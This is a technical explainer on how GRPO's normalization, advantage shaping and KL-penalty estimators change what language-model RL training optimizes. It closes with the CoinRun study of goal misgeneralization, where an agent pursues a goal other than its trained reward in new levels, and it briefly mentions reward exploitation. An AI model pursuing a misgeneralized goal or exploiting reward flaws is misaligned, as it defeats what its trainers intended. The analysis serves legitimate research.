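| Total | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.03 | +0.048 |

Total success falls by 0.03, so an accurate value head's average prediction would fall from 0.255 to 0.24. The actor's arcsine objective still rises by about 0.05.

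As with the missing discount factor $\gamma^t$, this conflict requires shared parameters. If each prompt had its own, the actor could improve on B without affecting A. Suppose that increasing one shared parameter lowers A's success rate by 1 point for every 0.4 points it adds to B's. Following the gradient of total success would decrease this parameter. The arcsine gradient weights A's loss by 2 and B's gain by 10, so following it increases the parameter, because $10 \times 0.4$ is greater than $2 \times 1$. If the ratio of B's gain to A's loss stays fixed, training converges with A's success rate at about 0.42 and B's at about 0.04.

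With only one prompt, maximizing $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ gives the same best policy as maximizing $p$, because the first always rises with the second. With many prompts, the best policy is still the same if the model can learn to solve all of them every time. Davis and Recht compare the choice of objective to choosing between two standard classifier losses, which agree when the data can be separated perfectly. They see no reason to prefer any transformation to plain $p$, and they say the practical effect of a transformation on a mixed set of prompts is hard to guess.

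### Finite groups weaken the effect

Real groups are small, and the arcsine formula can then be far off. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update for a single group. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, with at least one of each kind, it is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and wrong answers. The multiplier is the group's own standard deviation. Without the division, it would be the square of that number.

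A prompt gives no update when its sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. This happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the prompt and $G$ is the number of answers. With eight answers, the probability is 0.8% for a prompt the model solves half the time and 92% for one it solves 1% of the time.

The remaining groups differ little in weight. The standard deviation of a mixed group of eight lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.5. Averaging over all possible groups of eight gives a weight of 1.86 at $p = 0.5$ and 2.61 at $p = 0.01$, compared with 2 and 10 from the large-group formula.

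As a result, with groups of eight answers, the trade between A and B lowers the objective that GRPO's expected update follows by about 0.04, so the actor would no longer favor it. The same calculation gives a small loss at 32 answers per prompt and a gain at 64. Bay and Yearick calculate that recovering 95% of the large-group gradient takes 11 answers for a prompt with $p = 0.5$ but 69 for one with $p = 0.05$.

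*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyzes only mixed groups and finds a related distortion. It shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this distortion but does not remove it. At $p = 0.01$, a mixed group of eight nearly always has exactly one correct answer, whose normalized advantage is 2.65. In a very large group, a correct answer's normalized advantage would be 9.95.

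When each group has two answers and rewards are right-or-wrong, every pair with one right and one wrong answer has a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it only doubles each update and the objective is still $p$. With graded rewards, the division keeps only the sign of the difference, so 0.9 against 0.8 counts as much as 1 against 0. This can change the best policy even for a single prompt. Suppose short answers always score 0.5, while long ones score 0.6 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise. Short answers have a higher average score (0.5 against 0.36), but the actor learns to write long ones because a long answer beats a short one 60% of the time.

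### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the uneven weighting a "question-level difficulty bias" and remove the division. Their version, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length. Dividing by length strengthens the push toward short correct answers and weakens the push away from long wrong ones, so among wrong answers it favors long ones over short ones.

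Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder MATH problems, which took 27 hours on eight A100 processors. The model's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 16.7% before training to 43.3% after, with the same prompt format. Dr. GRPO also stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer, more likely because it removes the division by response length than because it removes the division by the standard deviation of rewards. Since Liu and colleagues made both changes together, the AIME score is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

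In a smaller experiment, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to express confidence that matches its actual uncertainty. Removing only the division raised the score for this by 0.06 on average across tasks. The result may not carry over to getting more math problems right, which is quite a different task.

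Bay and Yearick estimated how much the weighting matters on real data using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. In the large-group limit, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time supply 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. The share from problems solved 40% to 60% of the time falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

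Groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect matter at least as much, because they yield no update. With eight answers per prompt, 44% of the problems would produce such a group in a given round, and with 64 answers 17% still would. About 11% of the problems had only correct or only incorrect answers across their 64 recorded attempts.

Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, using a separate one-parameter policy for each and starting from the Big-Math success rates. With groups of eight, the division raised the extreme prompts' share of the gradient only from 14.3% to 17.0%. After 150 steps, average success on the hardest quarter of prompts was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. If both versions used the same learning rate, part of the difference comes from larger steps, because the division at least doubles every nonzero update. Because the prompts share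 no parameters, the simulation can show faster learning on hard prompts but not any resulting harm to performance on other prompts.

### The division as an adaptive step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as a way to choose a better step size for each prompt. Gradient ascent can safely take larger steps where the slope changes slowly. In the paper's model, the curvature of a prompt's success probability $p$ is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is small for prompts that the model nearly always fails or solves. Over the region a single step can reach, the paper bounds the curvature by a multiple of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the number GRPO divides by.

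They prove that the division improves the convergence guarantee by a factor of

$$C = \tfrac{5}{2} \times \text{average standard deviation of the rewards},$$

where the average is over prompts and training steps. The guarantee is better than for the undivided update when $C$ is below 1, which means an average standard deviation below 0.4. If every prompt stayed between 20% and 80% success, it would be no better.

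The proof assumes exact gradients, a simple policy with fixed features, and one correct answer per prompt. It also assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect any other, which rules out the trade-off between A and B. The proof therefore doesn't address the complaint about difficulty bias. Although the division can speed up learning when prompts are independent, it can still favor the wrong trade-offs when training on one prompt affects others.

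Ge and colleagues measured the interference in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Gradients for different prompts were nearly perpendicular at the start of training but became more closely aligned or opposed later. Their proxy for curvature correlated with reward variance at 0.41 when they measured both at the same point in training, and hardly at all when they measured them at different points.

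They then compared three ways of scaling the advantages, all with eight answers per prompt and the prompt's own mean as the baseline. The table shows accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Divide by | 1.5B, GSM8K easy | 1.5B, GSM8K hard | 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 7B, MATH levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 85.9 ± 0.6 |
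| The minibatch's standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 0.6 |
| Nothing | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 | 86.1 ± 0.6 |

For the small model, normalizing within prompts beat not dividing by 2.1 to 4.2 points and beat minibatch normalization by 1.1 to 2.6. The comparison with minibatch normalization is more informative because both methods include a division and differ mainly in how they weight prompts relative to each other. The small model improved on plain success, which the arcsine objective does not directly maximize, so the division probably helped by changing how the model learned.

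The 7B model showed no such advantage. The researchers measured accuracy on the training problems, and the model already solved 68% of them, so few groups contained both correct and incorrect answers, and those that did had similar success rates. In another 7B run, on harder problems, normalizing within prompts scored about 6 points higher on the AMC competition benchmark than training without the division, but this comparison used a single seed and a small test.

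Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, which keeps the division but samples each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation of its rewards. A prompt with $p = 0.5$ is then sampled five times as often as one with $p = 0.01$, which cancels its fivefold smaller weight, so the average update again follows the gradient of total success. Their guarantee for this method doesn't require prompts to be independent. On the 7B model's training problems, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, one point above the undivided update. Some of that gain may come from spending fewer samples on problems the model already solves.

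The choice of which prompts to sample therefore sets the objective, just as the advantages do. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves this for sampling rules in general. It also shows that discarding unanimous groups after sampling them, as DAPO does, leaves the objective unchanged and only rescales the update. The paper's own sampler, ARCUS, keeps GRPO's advantages and gradually shifts toward harder prompts. It raised average accuracy on six math benchmarks by 2.8 to 2.9 points over GRPO across three models. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version that generated no more answers than GRPO scored 37.0%, compared with GRPO's 34.8%. ARCUS also avoids prompts likely to produce unanimous groups, so we can't tell from these gains which objective is better.

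### Choosing another objective on purpose

If normalization changes the objective anyway, we could pick the objective first and derive the advantages from it. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give a recipe for this. Choose a function $F(p)$, estimate $p$ by the group's success rate $\hat p$, and give each answer the advantage

$$A_i = F'(\hat p)\,(R_i - \hat p).$$

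When groups are large, the expected update follows the gradient of $F(p)$. Setting $F(p) = p$ in the recipe gives the update without dividing by the standard deviation, and setting $F(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ gives GRPO. When groups are small, the update is a biased estimate of the gradient of $F(p)$, as it is in GRPO.

One useful choice is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct:

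$$F(p) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad F'(p) = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

This suits tasks where a user can check several attempts and keep one that works. The table compares the weight that several objectives give to a small gain in $p$. Davis and Recht show that training only on correct answers and averaging over them gives approximately the logarithm as the objective, and that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives the log-odds.

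| $F(p)$ | Weight at $p=0.01$ | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 101 | 4 | 101 |
| pass@8 | 7.5 | 0.06 | practically 0 |

The trade between A and B improves pass@8, because the chance of solving A within eight attempts falls only from 99.6% to 99.2%, while the chance of solving B rises from 8% to 22%. So giving up single-attempt success on one prompt for a smaller gain on a harder one can be worthwhile. But GRPO's arcsine weighting is a poor substitute for pass@k, because it also puts extra weight on prompts that the model already solves almost every time.

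Thrampoulidis and colleagues also derive the objectives of existing methods. An earlier technique adjusted GRPO's advantages to improve pass@k without starting from an explicit objective. In large groups, this technique maximizes $\frac{2}{k}\arcsin\sqrt{\text{pass@}k}$, which is GRPO's transformation applied to pass@k.

Another common adjustment multiplies GRPO's update by $1-\hat p$, so that hard prompts count for more. Its objective is

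$$\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The second term is the standard deviation of the reward. It is largest at $p = 0.5$, so it works as a bonus for leaving some probability on wrong answers, much as an entropy bonus rewards randomness. The sum of the two terms still rises until $p = 1$, so the best policy for a single prompt is still to always answer correctly. If the second term were doubled, the objective would peak at $p = 0.75$, and the actor would be trained to get a quarter of its answers wrong.

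### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

So far each answer's reward has depended only on that answer. Some training methods also reward an answer for differing from the others in its group, to keep the model's output varied. Subtracting the group mean then changes the objective, even before any division. An answer that differs from the others gets a bonus but also raises their rewards, which increases the mean subtracted from its own reward.

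Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, calculate the result. In a group of $K$ answers, GRPO gives a pairwise diversity bonus only

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

of the weight it has in the true gradient of the average reward. That is nothing for two answers, a third for four, and three sevenths for eight. With two answers, both receive the same bonus, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. A value head trained on these rewards would include the bonus in its prediction, while the actor ignored it completely.

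Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further distortion, which Gao and colleagues studied in a task with four possible answers. The answers had quality scores of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the reward added a diversity bonus. The table shows the probability of the best answer at the fixed point. They computed the normalized values numerically, then trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to check two of them.

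| Answers per group | Without division | With division, predicted | With division, trained 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | not trained |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 | not trained |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

Normalization moved the fixed point by up to 0.19, and the trained models ended within 0.01 of the predictions. The effect doesn't shrink steadily with group size. It nearly disappears with groups of six answers but reappears with groups of eight. This is unusually direct evidence that normalization can change where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. The evidence comes from a task with only four possible answers, which made the fixed point computable.

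The policy that maximizes the average reward in this task gives the best answer a probability of 0.54. Normalization therefore moved the actor closer to that policy with four and eight answers per group, but only by accident. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit on GlobalOpinionQA, where they trained the model to reproduce the distribution of survey answers in a given country. The untrained model's squared error was 0.197. With two answers per group, GRPO raised the error to 0.491 without the division and 0.508 with it, because the model had collapsed onto the majority answer. With four answers, the error was 0.181 without the division and 0.207 with it.

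The proposed remedy, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It reduced the error to 0.081 with two answers per group and 0.074 with four. For a simple diversity bonus, a larger coefficient can also correct GRPO. Tripling it in groups of four moved the trained model to the same solution as Team-GRPO, but no coefficient can help in groups of two because the bonus always cancels.

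## Does the critic see the penalty for drifting from a reference model?

The critic learns to predict the penalty only if the code includes it in the reward. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the value head learns to predict reward minus future penalty. GRPO as first published adds the penalty to the actor's loss instead, so a value head trained on GRPO's rewards would not include it. The placement also changes what the actor maximizes. Common estimators of the penalty can have the wrong gradient when used in the loss, and group normalization rescales a penalty inside the reward but not one added after normalization.

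The penalty keeps the actor, a language model, close to a fixed reference model, which is usually the actor as it was before reinforcement learning. It is meant to stop the actor from exploiting flaws in the reward or losing abilities it already had.

### Entropy as a special case

The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy to the reference. If the reference gives all $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions the same probability, the divergence is

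$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{1/|\mathcal{A}|} = \ln|\mathcal{A}| - H(\pi).$$

Subtracting the penalty then has the same effect as adding $\beta H$, apart from a constant. A KL penalty in the loss therefore corresponds to an entropy bonus, and a KL penalty in the reward corresponds to an entropy reward. When the penalty is in the reward, the constant also lowers the return with every extra step.

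### Two places for the penalty

Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on training language models, gives the usual PPO design. The score $R$ arrives with the last token, $T$, and every token pays a penalty:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R - \beta\log\dfrac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} & t = T \\[2mm] -\beta\log\dfrac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} & t < T \end{cases}$$

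The code computes returns and advantages from these rewards, so the actor and critic share one objective, as they do with an entropy reward.

GRPO computes its advantages from the scores alone and subtracts the penalty separately. For $G$ answers with lengths $|o_i|$, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(L^{\text{CLIP}}_{i,t} - \beta\,\hat D_{i,t}\Big)\bigg], \qquad \hat D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi},$$

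where $\hat D$ estimates the divergence from the one token the model sampled.

Suppose a model has become practically certain to write a particular three-token answer, which is correct and scores 1. The reference model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no discounting, a well-trained value head would make these predictions:

| Before token | Penalty for that token | Prediction, penalty in reward | Prediction, penalty in loss |
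|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.770 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.839 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.861 | 1 |

When the reward includes the penalty, the critic's prediction rises over the course of the answer because fewer penalties remain, even though success is certain throughout. The prediction at the start of this answer would also be lower than at a point where the model succeeds only 80% of the time but has no penalties left.

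The difference can be large in long answers. Lambert lists 0.01 to 0.1 as typical values of $\beta$. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token, the penalty on a 1,000-token answer totals between 0.1 and 1, and a penalty of 1 cancels the whole reward for a correct answer.

### What a loss on each token leaves out

An early token affects which tokens come later, and so which penalties the model will pay. The exact gradient of the divergence over a whole answer accounts for this:

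$$\mathbb{E}\bigg[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{k \ge t}\log\frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\bigg]$$

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that a separate loss on each token gives at best the terms with $k = t$. In the three-token answer, the first token's weight would then include a penalty of 0.069 instead of 0.230. The naive entropy bonus also leaves out the terms for later tokens.

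### An unbiased estimate with the wrong gradient

Summing over a whole vocabulary at every position is expensive, so most code estimates the divergence from the sampled token. There are three common estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post:

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

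On fresh data, $k_1$ and $k_3$ are unbiased, meaning that they equal the divergence on average. GRPO uses $k_3$, which is never negative and usually less noisy than $k_1$. But the gradient of an average over the policy's own samples has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

Putting $k$ in the loss and differentiating gives only the first part. Putting it in the reward gives only the second.

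For example, if there are two possible tokens, the reference might give each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The policy's true KL divergence from the reference is then 0.368, and the slope of that divergence with respect to the log-odds of the more likely token is 0.198.

| Estimator | Average value | Average slope, in the loss | Average slope, in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
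| $k_1$ | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| $k_2$ | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| $k_3$ | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

When used in the loss, $k_1$ applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. Tang and Munos show that $k_3$ gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, and that $k_2$ has the right gradient even though its value is biased.

Only $k_1$ is correct when the penalty is part of the reward. The slope for $k_3$ has the wrong sign in this example, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. The $k_3$ penalty is 2.39 for the rare token and 0.14 for the common one, although the policy would have to produce the rare token more often to return to the reference. With $k_1$, the rare token's penalty is −1.61, which acts as a reward.

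The wrong gradient changes the policy that training converges to. Suppose the first token gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0, with $\beta = 0.1$ and no normalization. With $k_1$ in the reward, the actor ends up choosing the first token 99.995% of the time, and an exact value head predicts 0.931 because it subtracts the penalty. With $k_3$ in the loss, the actor ends up choosing the first token only 95.2% of the time, yet a value head would make a higher prediction, 0.952.

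*fg-expo* (2026), a method for training models to reason, still puts $k_3$ in the loss and calls it unbiased, which is true of its value but not of its gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a language model report, corrects the problem by multiplying $k_3$ by the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ before differentiating. On fresh data this restores the missing part of the gradient, which in the example gives $0.400 - 0.202 = 0.198$. The ratio also corrects for the use of old data, a mismatch in GRPO's penalty that *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) identified earlier. The correction does not add the penalties of later tokens.

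The DeepSeek report gives a practical reason for the change. The weight that $k_3$ puts on a token's gradient is $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which has no lower limit. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.1 under the reference to 0.001, the weight is −99, compared with −4.6 for $k_2$. A few such tokens can dominate an update. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) chose $k_2$ because its method compares whole answers, which makes the exponential in $k_3$ unstable.

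### How the estimators compare in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, with $k_1$ or $k_3$ in either the reward or the loss. They used fresh data for every update and penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. They trained with RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other answers to the prompt from each answer's reward and doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

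| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Stable | Unstable at several weights |
| $k_3$ | Partial or complete collapse at every weight | Stable |

This fits the gradients in the two-token example, including the noise from $k_1$ in the loss and the wrong sign of $k_3$ in the reward. Of the two stable versions, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's scores with it were on average 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19.1% higher on college science questions, which were not part of the training. Llama's were 15.9% and 3.7% higher, respectively. The policy kept more entropy with $k_3$ in the loss, as the example would suggest, though Shah and colleagues say this doesn't directly explain the difference in scores.

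The two stable versions differ in the direction of the divergence and in whether they count the penalties on later tokens. Only the version with the penalty in the reward counts them, so we can't tell how much of its gain comes from that. Adding $k_3$ to both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient, also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone, but it also counts the penalties on later tokens.

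Tang and Munos found little difference on a similar task. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar training rewards at any given distance from the reference. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the direction of the divergence hardly mattered. In their main comparison, they used $\beta = 0.001$, a fiftieth of Shah and colleagues' smallest weight, and measured training reward instead of results on separate tests. Either could explain the different results.

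The choice mattered much more when the policy started far from the reference. Tang and Munos trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimizing the divergence between them. With $k_3$ in the loss, the divergence hardly fell. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and versions that counted later tokens reduced it faster.

A correct penalty doesn't always help. In Shah and colleagues' MATH runs, larger penalty weights lowered scores, and a model they trained to predict the inputs and outputs of code did best with no penalty. The DeepSeek report says that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics. The penalty was more useful when the training data came from policies several updates old. Without it, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became unstable on an arithmetic game, and adding either $k_1$ to the reward or $k_3$ to the loss prevented this.

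### Before or after group normalization

Combining the reward and the penalty is harder in GRPO, because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that the order of the two operations changes the objective. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer to a prompt and $K$ the expected total log-ratio of an answer. In large groups, the expected updates are

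$$\text{penalty inside the reward:}\quad \frac{\nabla p - \beta\nabla K}{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad\qquad \text{penalty added afterward:}\quad \frac{\nabla p}{\sigma} - \beta\nabla K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\tilde\sigma$ is their standard deviation after subtracting the penalties. The first update rescales the penalty along with the reward. If the penalties add little to the spread, a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.02 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.1 for one it solves 1% of the time. The second update applies the penalty after normalization, so the weight stays at 0.01 for both prompts, and the update follows the previous section's arcsine objective minus $\beta K$.

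Yao and colleagues treat the first update as a distortion because they take the arcsine objective as given. If the aim is instead to maximize $p - \beta K$, the first update keeps the intended balance within each prompt, and the second changes it. A penalty added after normalization has weight $\beta\sigma$ relative to a gain in $p$, or 0.005 for the half-solved prompt and 0.001 for the hard one. Similarly, when PPO normalizes advantages across a batch, a penalty in the reward keeps its weight relative to the reward, but the relative weight of a penalty in the loss drifts, as an entropy bonus's does.

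Putting the penalty inside the reward is risky when all the answers in a group are right, because normalization can magnify small differences in the penalty. Suppose four correct answers have weighted penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Their adjusted rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97, which normalization turns into advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Differences of 0.01 now affect training as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does in another group. If GRPO normalizes only the original rewards, these four answers have advantages of zero and the penalty stays small.

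Yao and colleagues' own method, FRPO, normalizes the original rewards and then subtracts the penalty for the current and later tokens:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} - \beta\sum_{k \ge t}\log\frac{\pi(a_{i,k} \mid s_{i,k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{i,k} \mid s_{i,k})}$$

The experiments used three Qwen3 base models, trained on about 12,000 math problems with five answers per prompt. Putting the penalty inside the reward made training collapse for all three models. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems that the other versions solved at least once in 16 attempts.

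| Model | Test | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 27.0 |
| 1.7B | AIME 2025 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| 4B | AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| 4B | AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| 30B | AIME 2024 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| 30B | AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

FRPO was far ahead on the largest model, but a penalty in the loss did better on the 4B model. Each test has only 30 problems, and the paper's error estimates come from resampling answers, so they don't cover variation between training runs. The listed settings include $\beta = 0.01$ for FRPO but no value for the other penalties, so it's hard to judge whether the comparison was fair.

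The collapses seem to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward. Normalization could explain the difference, since RLOO doesn't divide by a standard deviation and can't magnify small penalties in a group of equally good answers. But the experiments also used different models, and Yao and colleagues allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, eight times Shah and colleagues' limit. Neither group tested the same setup with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

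### What the libraries do by default

The popular open-source library verl leaves out the penalty by default. Its documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, last updated in June 2025, lists separate options for adding the penalty to the reward and to the loss, each with a default weight of 0.001 when switched on. A PPO value head trained with verl's defaults therefore predicts reward alone, even though PPO for language models traditionally includes the penalty.

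Users who put the penalty in the loss can choose among $k_1$, $k_2$, $k_3$ and the full sum over the vocabulary. The "k3+" option reports the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$, which is correct for each token on fresh data. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and note that Prime-RL appears to have removed its penalty from the loss. In 2025, Tang and Munos named TRL and Open Instruct among the projects that might be affected by the gradient problems they described.

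## Can these terms explain a value head and a policy that favor different goals?

Entropy bonuses, clipping and advantage normalization probably don't explain the best-known case, the CoinRun experiment. All three affect what the agent learns from its training levels, where moving right, reaching the end wall and getting the coin all earned the same reward. The conflict between actor and critic showed up only after researchers changed the environment. More likely, the actor and critic came to rely on different features of the game. However, no published experiment seems to have varied the loss terms and measured the disagreement.

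### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a PPO agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still played competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it trained on.

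On 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic predicted much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels most affected the prediction highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to compare the critic with the actor. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked just before the agent passed through. An actor that agreed with the critic should have stayed at the wall or returned after passing through. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall. They attribute the difference to inductive biases, which are a learner's tendencies to settle on one rule when several fit the data.

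Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the basic *CoinRun* experiment with a solid wall. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a policy that chose randomly among three rightward moves. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. That behavior fits both "move right" and "go to the wall", which the permeable wall helps distinguish.

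The actor and critic in the original experiment shared a residual convolutional network. The entropy bonus had a weight of 0.01, the clip range was 0.2, the discount was 0.999, and the code normalized rewards. The published settings don't list advantage normalization, but the agent probably used it. The researchers built on *train procgen pytorch*, whose developer tried to match OpenAI's baselines code as closely as possible. CleanRL's *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)* lists advantage normalization and critic-loss clipping among the core details of the baselines code.

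### Target gaps and generalization gaps

A target gap exists when the actor's loss favors a different policy than the one that maximizes the return the critic predicts. This gap can persist even if both networks learn perfectly. In the left/right example, an entropy bonus made the actor often take the worse action, even though the critic's values for both actions were exact.

A generalization gap exists when the actor and critic agree on the training data but generalize differently to new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well in training but differ elsewhere, with inductive biases and chance determining which one training finds. An actor and a critic are two functions, so each can learn a different rule even if their losses match perfectly.

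The CoinRun result looks like a generalization gap. On training levels, the actor moved right and the critic's predictions were highest near the wall at the right-hand end, so there was no visible conflict. Those high predictions were correct, because an agent next to the wall was about to get the coin. Neither network had trained on a state beyond the wall.

PPO also does nothing to make the actor act on the critic's predictions in a new environment. The critic affects the actor only during training, through the advantages. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 9 at the wall and 5 beyond it. Walking through the wall then gives a one-step advantage estimate of $0.999 \times 5 - 9$, or about −4. If training continued in these levels, the actor would at first learn to stop at the wall. Later, the critic would learn that waiting there earns nothing.

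The loss terms are poor candidates for explaining why a value head and a policy favor different goals. PPO's loss depends only on what the networks output for the states in the training data. Two actors with the same action probabilities in all those states have the same loss, even if one would stop at a permeable wall and the other would walk through it. A loss term can't favor either actor directly, but it could still influence which one training produces by changing the path of learning or the states the agent visits.

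### What each term would predict

No experiment has tested these terms on this question, so the predictions below are inferences from how the terms work.

A tabular actor trained with an entropy bonus still ranks actions in the same order as an accurate critic, so the bonus doesn't explain a policy that favors the action the critic values less. If the critic valued staying at the wall more than passing through, the actor would choose to pass through less than half the time. The agent passed through in 114 of 114 episodes, which implies a true rate above about 97%, with 95% confidence. For an actor trained with the bonus to be that consistent in a single choice, the value of passing through would have to exceed the value of staying by about 3.5 times the temperature. An episode involves many choices, so a fairly random agent might eventually pass through a permeable wall, but it should also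 sometimes go back.

The entropy bonus was also small. At a temperature of 0.01, an actor choosing between two actions gives the one that is worse by 0.05 in normalized reward a probability of only 0.7%. The bonus encourages the actor to spread its probability over several ways of moving right, such as running and jumping, but it would do the same for an actor heading for the wall, because the two actors behave identically on training levels.

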